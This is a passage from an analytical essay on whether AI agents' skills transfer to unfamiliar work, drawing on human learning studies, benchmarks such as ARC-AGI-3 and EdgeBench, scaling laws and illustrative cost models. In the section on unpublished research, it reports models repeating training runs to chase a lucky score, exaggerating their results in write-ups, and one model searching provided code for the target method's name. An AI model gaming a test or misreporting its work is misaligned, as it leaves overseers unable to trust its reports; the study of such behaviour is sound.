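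The games have a lot in common, however. They are all abstract, turn-based puzzles, and the same approach of exploring, guessing the rules and planning works for all of them. Like Harlow's monkeys, a model could get better at learning this kind of problem without learning other kinds any faster. Anyone can play some of the games online, and a developer could build thousands of similar ones for training. OpenAI had about six months to do this between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra's result, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

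In the public ARC Prize contest, entrants build systems specifically for the test, and the systems must run without an internet connection. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. Effort aimed at one format can therefore produce high scores, even when every puzzle in the final test is new to the system. The system doesn't also need to be able to run a company's accounts or prove theorems.

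Commercial video games are weaker evidence. Pokémon FireRed came out in 2004, and detailed player guides to it could have been in a model's pretraining data. GPT-5.6 Sol still had to apply that information over a very long game, which earlier models struggled to do, but it wasn't learning the rules from scratch. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went in six months from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Better planning in general could explain this, but so could practice on strategy games.

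### Research that nobody has done yet

A model can't have memorized a discovery that nobody has published. Epoch AI used this idea to test whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access, and had to improve on a strong existing method. Epoch AI scored them by the share of SDPO's gain that they achieved:

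$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{\text{score of the AI's method} - \text{score of the existing method}}{\text{score of SDPO} - \text{score of the existing method}}$$

The full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), gives the shares as 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for Claude Fable 5. In a summary with the same title, Owen and Bye (2026) explain that GPT-5.6 Sol's method reached 35% on a generous reading but made training much slower, and that adjusting for time lowers the figure to 15%. The method also seems to copy earlier work. They count Fable 5's result as no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to try to get a lucky score, and both exaggerated their results in their write-ups.

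By the time Epoch AI finished its report, companies had released newer models that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, but it based its method on a partial copy of SDPO and searched the code it was given for "SDPO". The scores alone therefore don't show that the new generation was better at inventing methods. These models also didn't match SDPO's full gain, so they had difficulty carrying out a known idea too.

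Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a less structured kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 for model use and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results on a six-point scale. One agent's paper scored 2 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

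The agents did all the engineering themselves, except for one software bug that the researchers fixed. Nine of Kirgis and colleagues' 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' initial ideas were also reasonable and resembled the human authors' own, but the agents gave up on them after small, unconvincing experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing it. A later run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in much the same way.

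Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The earlier *ResearchGym* (2026) included more runs but gave agents at most a day, and a GPT-5 agent beat the existing methods in 1 of 15 attempts. None of these experiments tested several generations of models on the same research problem under the same conditions, so they show where recent models fail but not how fast models are improving.

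### Why mathematics is different

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). The model had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It had tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*), so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Mathematicians didn't have these results, so the model can't have copied them from its training data.

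Models can do this and still fail at open-ended AI research partly because of how they are trained. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and a computer can check a proof or a numerical answer. Scoring a choice of research question takes experts, and it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Models therefore get far more useful practice in mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an AI reviewer able to judge research reliably could make reinforcement learning work for research too. Their AI reviewers rejected both bad papers, but nobody knows whether they would have recognized a good one.

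The problems also differ in how much is specified in advance. An open problem in mathematics usually comes with an exact statement of what would count as a solution. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had to decide what data to collect, what would count as evidence and when to abandon an idea, and they failed at those steps.

Checking also makes a low success rate useful. A company can try thousands of mathematics problems and publish only the successes. Suppose an agent could answer research questions as often as OpenAI's model made progress on mathematics problems, 9.3% of the time. Its chance of failing both of Kirgis and colleagues' tests would be

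$$(1 - 0.093)^2 \approx 0.82$$

or 82%. Two rejections are therefore compatible with a success rate that looked impressive in mathematics. In open-ended research, however, someone would have to read all the failures closely to find the few good papers.

Some of the contrast may also come from the difference in models. Kirgis and colleagues mainly tested Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's mathematics model came later and was probably stronger.

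The mathematics results show that models can go well beyond the answers in their training data. But proving a new theorem can still be fairly near transfer, since the model learned in training to write proofs and use the relevant techniques. A model can therefore produce original work of great value in a field where it has trained heavily, yet transfer little of that skill to research with no clear test of success.

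### What outsiders can't measure

Testing models on hidden games and unpublished papers only partly solves the problem of undisclosed training data. A model is unlikely to have seen the exact questions or answers, but we still can't tell how much it was trained on similar tasks, which determines whether its success counts as near or far transfer. These tests also go out of date quickly, as Epoch AI found with SDPO.

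Even invited assessors can publish only some of what they see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on unusually extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help its competitors. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, but details of training data could help competitors too. Companies can also leave important facts out of their standard documents. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's help in training a smaller model but did not mention it in the 81-page document describing the new models.

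An AI company could run the missing experiment by keeping several kinds of work, and anything closely similar, out of training for a few generations of models and checking whether each new model needed fewer examples to learn them. This would be commercially difficult because the most informative kinds of work to leave out are often ones that customers would pay for.

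## Can findings about people predict how trained agents will generalize?

Far transfer is rare in people, but we can infer that it will be rare in agents only if human training studies resemble the training of agents in the ways that affect transfer. If it is rare in agents, developers will have to keep training them for each new kind of work. Outsiders may rely on the human evidence because they can't measure how quickly successive frontier models learn unfamiliar work.

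### What a human training study measures

Someone who starts the memory programme Cogmed can already talk, read, plan a day and use a computer. Five weeks of exercises add a little narrow practice to years of varied experience. The experiment measures only the effect of the exercises. It can't show what the earlier years contributed, because the control group had them too.

The closest machine experiment is narrow reinforcement learning on a pretrained model, and its results are similar. People who trained with Cogmed gained about 0.09 times as much on tests of other abilities as on the memory tasks most like its exercises. Xi and colleagues' 7B agents had a transfer ratio of 0.08. The match is partly luck, since both ratios depend on which tests the researchers chose. But in both cases, narrow training of an experienced learner did little to improve performance beyond the trained task and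 closely similar ones.

Pretraining is more like childhood and schooling, though only loosely. Nobody could have predicted from the Cogmed results that schooling raises intelligence scores.

Escape velocity concerns a learner who practises hundreds or thousands of different kinds of work, a case psychologists have never observed. To study it in people, researchers would have to teach one group hundreds of trades and another only a few, then time both as they learned a new trade. They can't do this because nobody lives long enough to learn hundreds of trades.

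### Trained skills and learning algorithms

In its 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the learning algorithm that produced it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered both games with the same algorithm. Researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. People show the same pattern. A physicist can't practise medicine without training, but could have learned medicine with the same brain. The human ability to learn evolved among hunters on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory.

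A simple model shows how far transfer can be rare even though people learn new jobs fairly quickly. Suppose a learner's success rate after $n$ lessons is

$$s(n) = 1 - (1 - s_0)\,e^{-kn}$$

where $s_0$ is the success rate at the first attempt and $k$ is the speed of learning. The number of lessons needed to reach a target $T$ is then

$$n = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{1 - s_0}{1 - T}$$

With $k = 0.1$ and no head start, a learner needs about 16 lessons to reach 80%. Transfer that raises the first attempt to 20% reduces this to about 14. Doubling the speed of learning instead, with no head start, reduces it to 8. Most transfer studies measure something like $s_0$, but the time someone needs to learn a new job can depend much more on $k$.

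The human evidence therefore gives good reason to expect that agents trained on a narrow set of tasks will learn narrow skills, but little reason to expect that they will always learn new work slowly.

Agents won't necessarily learn new work quickly just because their learning algorithms are general. AlphaZero learned each game from scratch by playing millions of games against itself. An algorithm that works in every field but needs that much practice each time would produce a plateau. People also need more than a few examples to change professions, and the physicist who retrains as a doctor needs years of study. Forethought itself expects that when AI first matches human researchers at AI research, it will still need much more data than a person to learn a new skill.

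Forethought also limits its claim to algorithms that don't look highly specialised to the field they came from. That limit is reasonable, but it is hard to judge in advance how specialised an algorithm is, and the familiar examples are ones that turned out well.

The distinction between skill and algorithm blurs for language models, because in-context learning is a way of learning that a model acquires through training that changes its weights. Training can therefore improve how a model learns as well as its particular skills. For example, training taught Chen and colleagues' agents to work out what unlabelled buttons did. The dispute about escape velocity is largely about whether broad training also improves in-context learning for dissimilar tasks, which can't be settled by studying whether chess lessons help people with mathematics.

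### The same puzzles for children and models

A few researchers have given people and models the same materials instead of relying on an analogy between them. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) used puzzles about strings of letters. For example, if *ab* changes to *ac*, then *gh* should change to *gi*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Children aged 7 to 9, adults and four language models from 2024 attempted these puzzles first in the Latin alphabet. They then attempted them in the Greek alphabet, to test near transfer, and with a list of symbols, to test far transfer.

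The children and adults adapted easily to the symbol puzzles, but the models did poorly. The University of Amsterdam's *An 8 year old defeats AI* (2025) reports that the children solved 67% of these puzzles and the models 34%, with some scores below 20%. Stevenson and colleagues think that even young children understand an alphabet as an ordered sequence and can apply that understanding to any other ordered list, whereas the models mainly recognised familiar patterns.

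An earlier experiment found a similar gap. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) used analogy puzzles in which the alphabet was shuffled or replaced with symbols. People solved 75.3% of the puzzles, GPT-3 solved 48.8% and the newer GPT-4 solved 45.2%, according to *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026). People's most common mistake was applying a different rule.

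Critics argue from such results that models imitate similar puzzles in their training data instead of reasoning by analogy. Webb and colleagues (2025) dispute this. A model may instead understand the change but lose its place in an unfamiliar alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell checked for this by asking the models which letter came before or after another, and the models mostly answered correctly. But finding one neighbouring letter is easier than solving a whole puzzle, so the check doesn't fully rule out this explanation.

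Nobody appears to have repeated Stevenson and colleagues' experiment with 2026 models. The closest recent test is *ARCANA* (2026), which uses abstract grid puzzles. People averaged 69% when the graders overlooked small slips and 58% when they didn't. GPT 5.2 scored 51% at best, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 9%. Both models date from late 2025. They ran on their default reasoning settings, which may explain part of the gap between them.

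These comparisons depend heavily on whether the models use extended reasoning. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), people and models had to gather evidence and then decide. Extended reasoning was the main difference between strong and weak models. Many tests that find a wide gap leave it out. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which tested nine models without extended reasoning, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 98.8% on one type of problem and 30.1% on another. It concludes that models respond to how a problem looks instead of what it requires.

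People also respond to how a problem looks. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people and 46 models answered the same everyday questions about cause and effect. The people got 71% right on average. Small changes in wording often led both people and models to the wrong answer, and their errors were similar.

GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so frontier models probably no longer do only half as well as children on letter puzzles. The 2024 results are better evidence about the models tested then than about a lasting limit.

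### Learning one new ranking

Stevenson and colleagues tested what people and models could already do, while Han and McClelland's *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025) compared how they learn. Han and McClelland taught people and language models an invented ranking of five famous Americans, including Einstein and Elvis Presley, by skill at chess. In training, learners judged whether statements were true or false. Each statement compared two neighbours in the ranking, and their names always appeared in the same order. The test statements reversed the names or compared people further apart.

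The models were DeepSeek 67B, from late 2023, and Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, from 2024. Han and McClelland fine-tuned them on the statements. In a separate condition, they instead put the statements and correct answers in the prompt.

| Learner | Rounds of practice to pass 90% | Accuracy in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 86–90% |
| Fine-tuned models | 35 | 73–79% |
| Models with the statements in the prompt | 2 or fewer | Between the other two |

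The fine-tuned models recalled every statement they were trained on but did no better than chance when the order of the names was reversed, which would ordinarily count as very near transfer. A forecaster who relied on the human results would therefore have expected too much of fine-tuning and too little of in-context learning, which needed about a fifth as many rounds of practice as people did.

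Many of the people had turned the separate statements into a single ranked list, although nobody had suggested it. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than those who hadn't. Llama 3.1 hadn't made such a list for itself, but when Han and McClelland put one in its prompt, its answers were almost perfect.

The comparison somewhat favors people, because Han and McClelland excluded 18 of the 72 participants for failing to learn the statements, while all the models learned them. They fine-tuned the models by training a small set of added weights, and other training methods might give different results. This study, too, seems not to have been repeated with 2026 models.

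### Noticing and using what one knows

People who had read about the general and the fortress could usually apply the story to the radiation problem once they got a hint, but few thought of it without one. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) describe something similar in models. A model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" may fail to say who taught Aristotle, yet answer easily when the sentence is in its prompt. They argue that a model applies what it learned in training only when the new task is similar enough to the old one to cue that knowledge.

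They contrast this with experiments on rats from the 1920s onward. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they later became hungry, they ran straight to the food. They had learned where the food was when that knowledge was of no use to them, and used it later for a different task.

Lampinen and colleagues then gave models a memory system that always retrieved the relevant past experience and put it in the prompt, which fixed many of the failures. Like the experimenter's hint, this system spares the learner from having to notice what is relevant. A working agent would have to find the right memory by itself, which was also the hard step for people.

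*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) describes another remedy that people don't have. In its experiments, models generalized better when the researchers put the training material in a model's prompt, had the model draw conclusions from it, and added those conclusions to the training data. Developers still have to guess which conclusions will be useful later.

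Fine-tuning sometimes works better than in-context learning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), most models judged new strings from an artificial language better after fine-tuning than after in-context learning. Petty and colleagues (2026) put the rules themselves in the prompt. Most models handled small grammars, but all of them, including OpenAI's o3, performed near chance on the largest, which had up to 500 rules. A complicated new job may similarly be too much for a model to learn from its prompt alone.

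### Shared elements and variety

Thorndike and Woodworth's theory that skills transfer through shared elements also holds for simple neural networks. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) taught about 300 people where six plants grow on a ring-shaped map in summer and winter. Each plant's winter location was the same angle from its summer one, such as 120 degrees clockwise. People then learned six new plants, for which the angle was either the same, 30 degrees different or 180 degrees different. For each person, a small network was trained on the same examples in the same order.

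Both people and networks did best on the new plants when the angle was unchanged and worst when it differed by 180 degrees. But when they went back to the original plants, they made more mistakes after a 30-degree difference than after a 180-degree one, because they applied the new angle to the old plants.

The networks also show what a shared element might be. After learning two similar rules, a network represented both along the same internal dimensions, so changing one changed the other. But it represented the 180-degree rule along separate dimensions. Researchers can measure this overlap directly, whereas Thorndike and Woodworth had no independent way to count elements.

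People varied more than this suggests. With the 30-degree difference, 47.5% switched to the new rule for the old plants, and the rest mostly kept the old rule. Those who switched had also been better at applying the rule to a plant whose winter location they had never learned (81% against 69%). Holton and colleagues reproduced both types by changing the size of a network's starting weights.

The benefit of variety is also common to people and networks. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, showed learners a picture and asked for the right digit. Around it was a ring of pictures and digits, and the answer was always three places clockwise from the matching picture. Learners could work out that rule or memorize a digit for each picture. The researchers controlled how often each picture appeared:

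$$P(\text{picture of rank } r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}}$$

Every picture is equally common when $\alpha = 0$, while a single picture makes up 92% of the practice when $\alpha = 4$. One test used new pictures, which required the rule, and another used familiar pictures without the clues needed to apply it.

| Practice | People, by rule | People, from memory | Transformers, by rule | Transformers, from memory |
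|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied ($\alpha = 0$) | 86% | 7% | Near 100% | About 10% |
| Repetitive ($\alpha = 4$) | 17% | 97% | About 10% | Near 100% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Both people and transformers learned the rule when practice was varied and memorized the examples when it was repetitive. Two older types of network learned the practice examples but never the rule, so the benefit of variety depends partly on the learner.

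These networks were tiny and started with random weights, so the experiments support a shared principle but can't show how much a frontier agent will transfer. The experiments also tested new cases of one simple rule, which is near transfer.

### Human findings that don't carry over

The order of practice affects people and networks differently, so the order that works in a school course is a poor guide to training an agent. In Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's study, people who saw varied examples first and repetitive ones afterwards learned the rule better than people who had the opposite order, and remembered just as well. The transformers gained nothing from either order, because the second half of training erased what they had learned in the first. They needed both kinds of example mixed together throughout. Larger pretrained models may not share this weakness, since Xi and colleagues'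 agents lost only about 2 points in one environment after training in another.

We also can't use the amount of practice people need to predict how much training a model needs. Cogmed's five weeks, for example, have no equivalent in training steps. Many people understood the idea of converging forces after two stories and a few pointed questions, while the puzzle-trained models learned their reasoning steps from large numbers of worked solutions. But a model can take in a long manual in its prompt faster than anyone can read it.

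People and models may also differ in what they choose to learn. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), learners set their own goals. People explored a range of possibilities, while most of the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either scored poorly or kept using one solution that worked. Knowing what to ask better prepared Bransford and Schwartz's college students to learn about eagles, so a model that stops exploring early could miss much of what it needs in a new job. But GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main comparison, and newer agents explore the ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently enough to beat most people.

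## What would escape velocity and a plateau look like in numbers?

Under both hypotheses, a new kind of task takes less training than the first one did. The hypotheses differ on how fast the amount of training needed falls and whether it stops falling. The model below illustrates the difference with invented numbers.

Suppose the first kind of task costs 1 unit of training and the $k$-th kind costs

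$$c_k = k^{-a}$$

The exponent $a$ is how quickly earlier training makes later tasks cheaper. If $a$ is 0.5, the 4th kind costs half as much as the first, and the 100th a tenth as much. A plateau adds a floor $F$, so the cost becomes

$$c_k = \max(k^{-a},\, F)$$

The model also needs a threshold for when a few examples are enough. Here the threshold is 0.001 times the number of examples the first kind of task took, so if the first took 10,000, a new kind would take 10.

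| Exponent and floor | Total cost of 10,000 kinds | Kinds of task before a new one costs 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ = 0 | 10,000 | Never |
| $a$ = 0.5 | 199 | 1,000,000 |
| $a$ = 1 | 9.8 | 1,000 |
| $a$ = 1.5 | 2.6 | 100 |
| $a$ = 0.5, floor of 0.1 | 1,009 | Never |

If $a$ is 1.5, the total never exceeds about 2.6, however many kinds of task there are. If $a$ is 0.5, each new kind of task always needs fewer examples than the last, but developers would have to cover a million kinds before a few examples were enough for the next. In practice, such a slow decline would be hard to tell from a plateau, even though it has no floor. Escape velocity therefore needs a steep decline as well as a very low floor or none.

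In the last row, the first 100 kinds cost about 19 units and the other 9,900 cost 990 units, so nearly all the money is spent on tasks at the floor. If the first kind cost $1 million, all 10,000 would cost about $199 million without the floor and $1 billion with it.

The model treats all kinds of task as equally hard and equally related, but real tasks vary in both. If a company starts with the easiest work, its costs could rise later even if transfer is improving. Its costs could also fall through near transfer alone if it trains on many similar tasks in a row.

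### Early costs can hide a floor

With a floor of 0.1 and $a$ = 0.5, the first 100 kinds of task take exactly as much effort as they would without a floor. A floor that takes effect gradually is even harder to detect. In the table below, one curve levels off at 0.1 and the other falls towards zero.

| Kinds of task so far | With a floor: $0.1 + 0.9\,k^{-0.5}$ | Without a floor: $k^{-0.4}$ |
|---|---|---|
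| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Over the first 30 kinds, the curves differ by at most 5%, a gap that ordinary noise between training runs could easily hide. By the 10,000th kind, the cost on one curve is more than four times the cost on the other.

Robotics has some real figures of this type, because researchers there often count how many demonstrations a robot needs. In *RoboCasa365* (2026), pretraining that covered 300 simulated tasks let robots reach roughly the same performance on target tasks with a third of the demonstrations. If those were 300 different kinds of task, $a$ would be about 0.19:

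$$301^{-a} = \tfrac{1}{3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 301} \approx 0.19$$

At that rate, developers would need more than a quadrillion kinds of task before the effort for a new one fell to 0.001. But one saving isn't enough to determine the curve, because the effort might have fallen to a third after 20 tasks and stayed there, or it might be about to fall faster. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a similar result, in which a pretrained robot model needed a third to a fifth as much data for a task as a model trained on that task alone.

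### Why accuracy on unseen tasks is a different quantity

Most experiments on the breadth of training test an agent on unfamiliar tasks without letting it train on them. In *Agent-World* (2026), for example, the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments grew from 0 to nearly 2,000, with smaller gains after 500. The smaller gains look like the start of a plateau, but the experiment doesn't show how much training the agents would have needed to become reliable at those tests.

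An agent that starts at 60% but takes 1,000 practice attempts to reach 90% needs 20 times as much practice as one that starts at 40% and takes 50.

The same confusion can arise with published exponents. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained models of up to 14B and fitted the curve

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

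where $D$ is the amount of one ingredient of training and $L_\infty$ is the error that remains however much of it there is. The exponent was 0.41 for the number of environments, 0.26 for the number of tasks and 0.11 for repeated attempts at the same tasks. It was highest, at 0.44, for what He and colleagues call worlds, such as a new code repository or website. Doubling the number of worlds would therefore remove about 26% of the error that more worlds can remove. In one comparison, agents trained in 64 software environments drawn from eight repositories succeeded in unseen repositories 26.1% of the time, compared with 18.0% for agents whose 64 environments all came from one.

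The exponent 0.44 describes how error falls before an agent has practised a new task, so it can't be used as $a$ in the cost model, which describes how the cost of practice falls. Likewise, $L_\infty$ is a floor on error, not on cost. An agent might always do badly on its first day in an unfamiliar job and still learn the job from a page of instructions.

### Scaling laws for transfer

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a model's performance changes with its size or training. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, came close to measuring the cost of a new skill. They pretrained models on English text, fine-tuned them on code in the programming language Python, and worked out how much extra Python a model without pretraining would have needed to predict code equally well. They called this the effective data transferred, $D_T$:

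$$D_T = k\, D_F^{\,0.18}\, N^{\,0.38}$$

Here $D_F$ is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, $N$ is the number of weights in the model and $k$ is a constant. For a model with 40 million weights fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, pretraining on text helped as much as adding about 1,000 times that amount of Python. Making the model ten times larger helped about as much as using 100 times more Python.

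That decline is steep, but it comes from larger models, not broader training. The formula has no term for a floor, so fitting it couldn't have revealed one. Hernandez and colleagues fitted it only to cases where Python data was scarce, and they caution that it may not apply to reinforcement learning.

The benefit of pretraining also shrinks as a model learns more of the new skill. The ratio $D_T/D_F$ measures how much pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data, and it falls by a factor of about 6.6 whenever $D_F$ grows tenfold. Pretraining may therefore greatly reduce the data needed to learn a new job to a beginner's standard, but reduce the data needed to master it much less. Two forecasters who choose different standards could disagree about whether the same agent has reached a plateau.

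Earlier training can even make a new task harder to learn. When Python data was plentiful, the smallest pretrained models did worse than models trained only on Python, an effect Hernandez and colleagues call "ossification". *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) reports a similar effect in a small model that predicts the performance of Google's computing clusters. Versions from earlier in pretraining sometimes adapted better to unfamiliar tasks, especially those least like the pretraining tasks. Much larger models may not have this problem.

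Matthew Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, used a law that does allow for a floor:

$$L = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\, f^{-\beta} + E$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error after $p$ steps of pretraining and fine-tuning on $f$ examples, and $E$ is the error that no amount of training removes. $G$ is the "transfer gap", which remains even after unlimited pretraining. Solving for the number of examples needed to reach a given error, and letting $p$ grow without limit, gives

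$$f_{\text{floor}} = \left(\frac{G}{L - E}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $G$ is above zero, a demanding enough standard always requires some fine-tuning. This is the closest published equivalent of the floor in the cost model.

Barnett estimated $G$ by fine-tuning a model with 2.8 billion weights on five collections of data. $G$ was 2.57 for biographies from an invented world and 0.17 for recent mathematics papers. Under the fitted law, unlimited further pretraining would reduce the number of biographies the model needed by only about 14%, but would reduce the number of mathematics papers to roughly a fortieth. The uncertainty in the estimate of $G$ for the mathematics papers extends down to zero, which would mean the number needed had no floor.

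However, the gap is not a reliable measure of distance. It was smaller for the genome of a house cat (0.55) than for company emails that were in the pretraining data (0.60). Barnett attributes this to the model being able to learn very little from the genome, which left little for it to miss. These gaps also don't show that the floor is permanent, because Barnett tested only one model size and one collection of pretraining data, and suspects that larger models have smaller gaps.

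More recent work adds theory but doesn't estimate a floor for agents. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, proved that under one training method, the error after a few examples falls as earlier training grows. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) proved that new tasks need fewer examples as pretraining grows, if the part that developers must add to adapt the model also gets simpler. The dispute is over whether this holds for most human work.

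### Measurements of the cost itself

Comparing costs is awkward when one model learns from a prompt and another from fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put both on one scale. They looked for the shortest computer program $P$ that brings a model with weights $\theta$ up to a fixed score $\delta$ on a task $T$:

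$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P, \theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, examples for fine-tuning or changes to the weights. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised a 32B model's score on school mathematics problems to 72.2%. None of the models tested had scored above 29.6% before adaptation.

A 7B model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on the same problems. After the later stages of its training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved its score. Those stages had included practice material for these very problems, so training had already supplied much of the information needed, and the 500-fold difference overstates the saving. Finding even a short program can also take a great deal of data and computing, which its length doesn't reflect.

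The robotics company Generalist AI reports the pattern that most resembles escape velocity. According to IoT Tech News, the company found that as pretraining of its GEN-1.5 model went on, the number of weight updates needed for a new task fell from hundreds to tens and finally to one, using a minute of data. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports a success rate of 83% after ten updates on five minutes of data, and 59% after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds with no updates. These are the company's claims about its own product, and the tasks are short, simple manipulations. A 59% success rate would also be too low for most assembly lines.

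The best evidence on how fast language-model agents learn comes from *EdgeBench* (2026). ByteDance's Seed team gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 demanding tasks, with feedback along the way. The agents learned within the attempt, without changes to their weights. To reduce the influence of prior knowledge, the team picked 18 tasks on which all the models' first attempts scored about equally low, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. GPT-5.5 (April 2026) improved about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025).

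Points gained in two hours don't measure how long a model takes to reach a fixed standard, but other results in *EdgeBench* allow a rough comparison. Across all 134 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours. GPT-5.4 took just over ten hours to reach that level, and GLM-5.1 hadn't reached it after twelve. Some of this difference reflects what the models had already learned before the tasks began. Some of the improvement within a run also comes from having more tries. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked for 12 hours without a break and 36.1 on the best of six separate two-hour attempts, so accumulated experience added about 7 points.

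These results make it likely that newer models learn faster during a task. They don't show whether the improvement is as large for work unlike anything in the models' training, which is where a plateau would appear.

### What researchers would have to measure

Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner, in *Proposal*, suggested measuring how much computation an agent needs to perform well enough as its problems get more complex. The agent would have to pass a threshold on almost every test task, not just have a high average. A commenter on the proposal asked for the "exchange rate" between the diversity of training problems and their number, which is close to asking for the exponent $a$.

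Researchers would tell escape velocity from a plateau by counting how many examples or attempts agents need to reach a fixed standard, such as 90% success, on kinds of task that developers haven't seen.

| Training needed to reach the standard | Escape velocity | Plateau |
|---|---|---|
| As the breadth of earlier training grows | Falls until a few examples are enough | Stops falling while still substantial |
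| As tasks get further from earlier training | Becomes small even for distant tasks, though perhaps later | May become small for similar tasks but stays high for distant ones |
| From one model generation to the next | Keeps falling by a large factor, including for distant tasks | Settles at a similar level for distant tasks |

Comparing generations can't show why the cost fell, because newer models differ in size and pretraining as well as breadth. To find out, developers would have to train copies of one model on widely different numbers of kinds of task, then teach every copy the same new ones. The range matters because, in the invented example with the gradual floor, a test with 30 kinds of task would show no difference, while one with 10,000 would show a fourfold difference.

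Researchers also lack a measure of the distance between tasks. If the developer shared its training data, specialists could instead rank the new tasks by their distance from that data before anyone sees the results. This would keep people from calling a task "near" just because an agent learned it quickly. Each generation of agents would also need new tasks of the same kinds.

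## What do forecasters conclude about escape velocity and a plateau?

No company has published the measurements that would distinguish escape velocity from a plateau, so forecasters argue from analogies with earlier AI systems and from how companies spend money. Several now think AI could automate most work even if skills never transfer far.

### A "GPT-3 moment" for reinforcement learning

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, make the most explicit prediction of escape velocity. Their company, Mechanize, sells training environments, so it stands to profit if AI developers believe the prediction.

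Before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, developers usually pretrained a model on general text and then fine-tuned it for each task. OpenAI pretrained GPT-3 on so much text that it could do many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, often better than models fine-tuned for them. Barnett and colleagues think reinforcement learning is still at the stage before GPT-3, with models that train in a few environments and do badly in others. They predict that training in thousands of varied environments will produce agents that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

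They estimate the amount of practice from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. If each problem takes a person five minutes, that is

$$600{,}000 \times 5 \text{ minutes} = 50{,}000 \text{ hours} \approx 6 \text{ years}$$

of continuous work. R1's reinforcement learning took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ calculations. Spending as much on reinforcement learning as companies spend on pretraining a frontier model would take about 1,000 times as many, so the practice would grow to

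$$6 \text{ years} \times \frac{6 \times 10^{26}}{6 \times 10^{23}} = 6{,}000 \text{ years}$$

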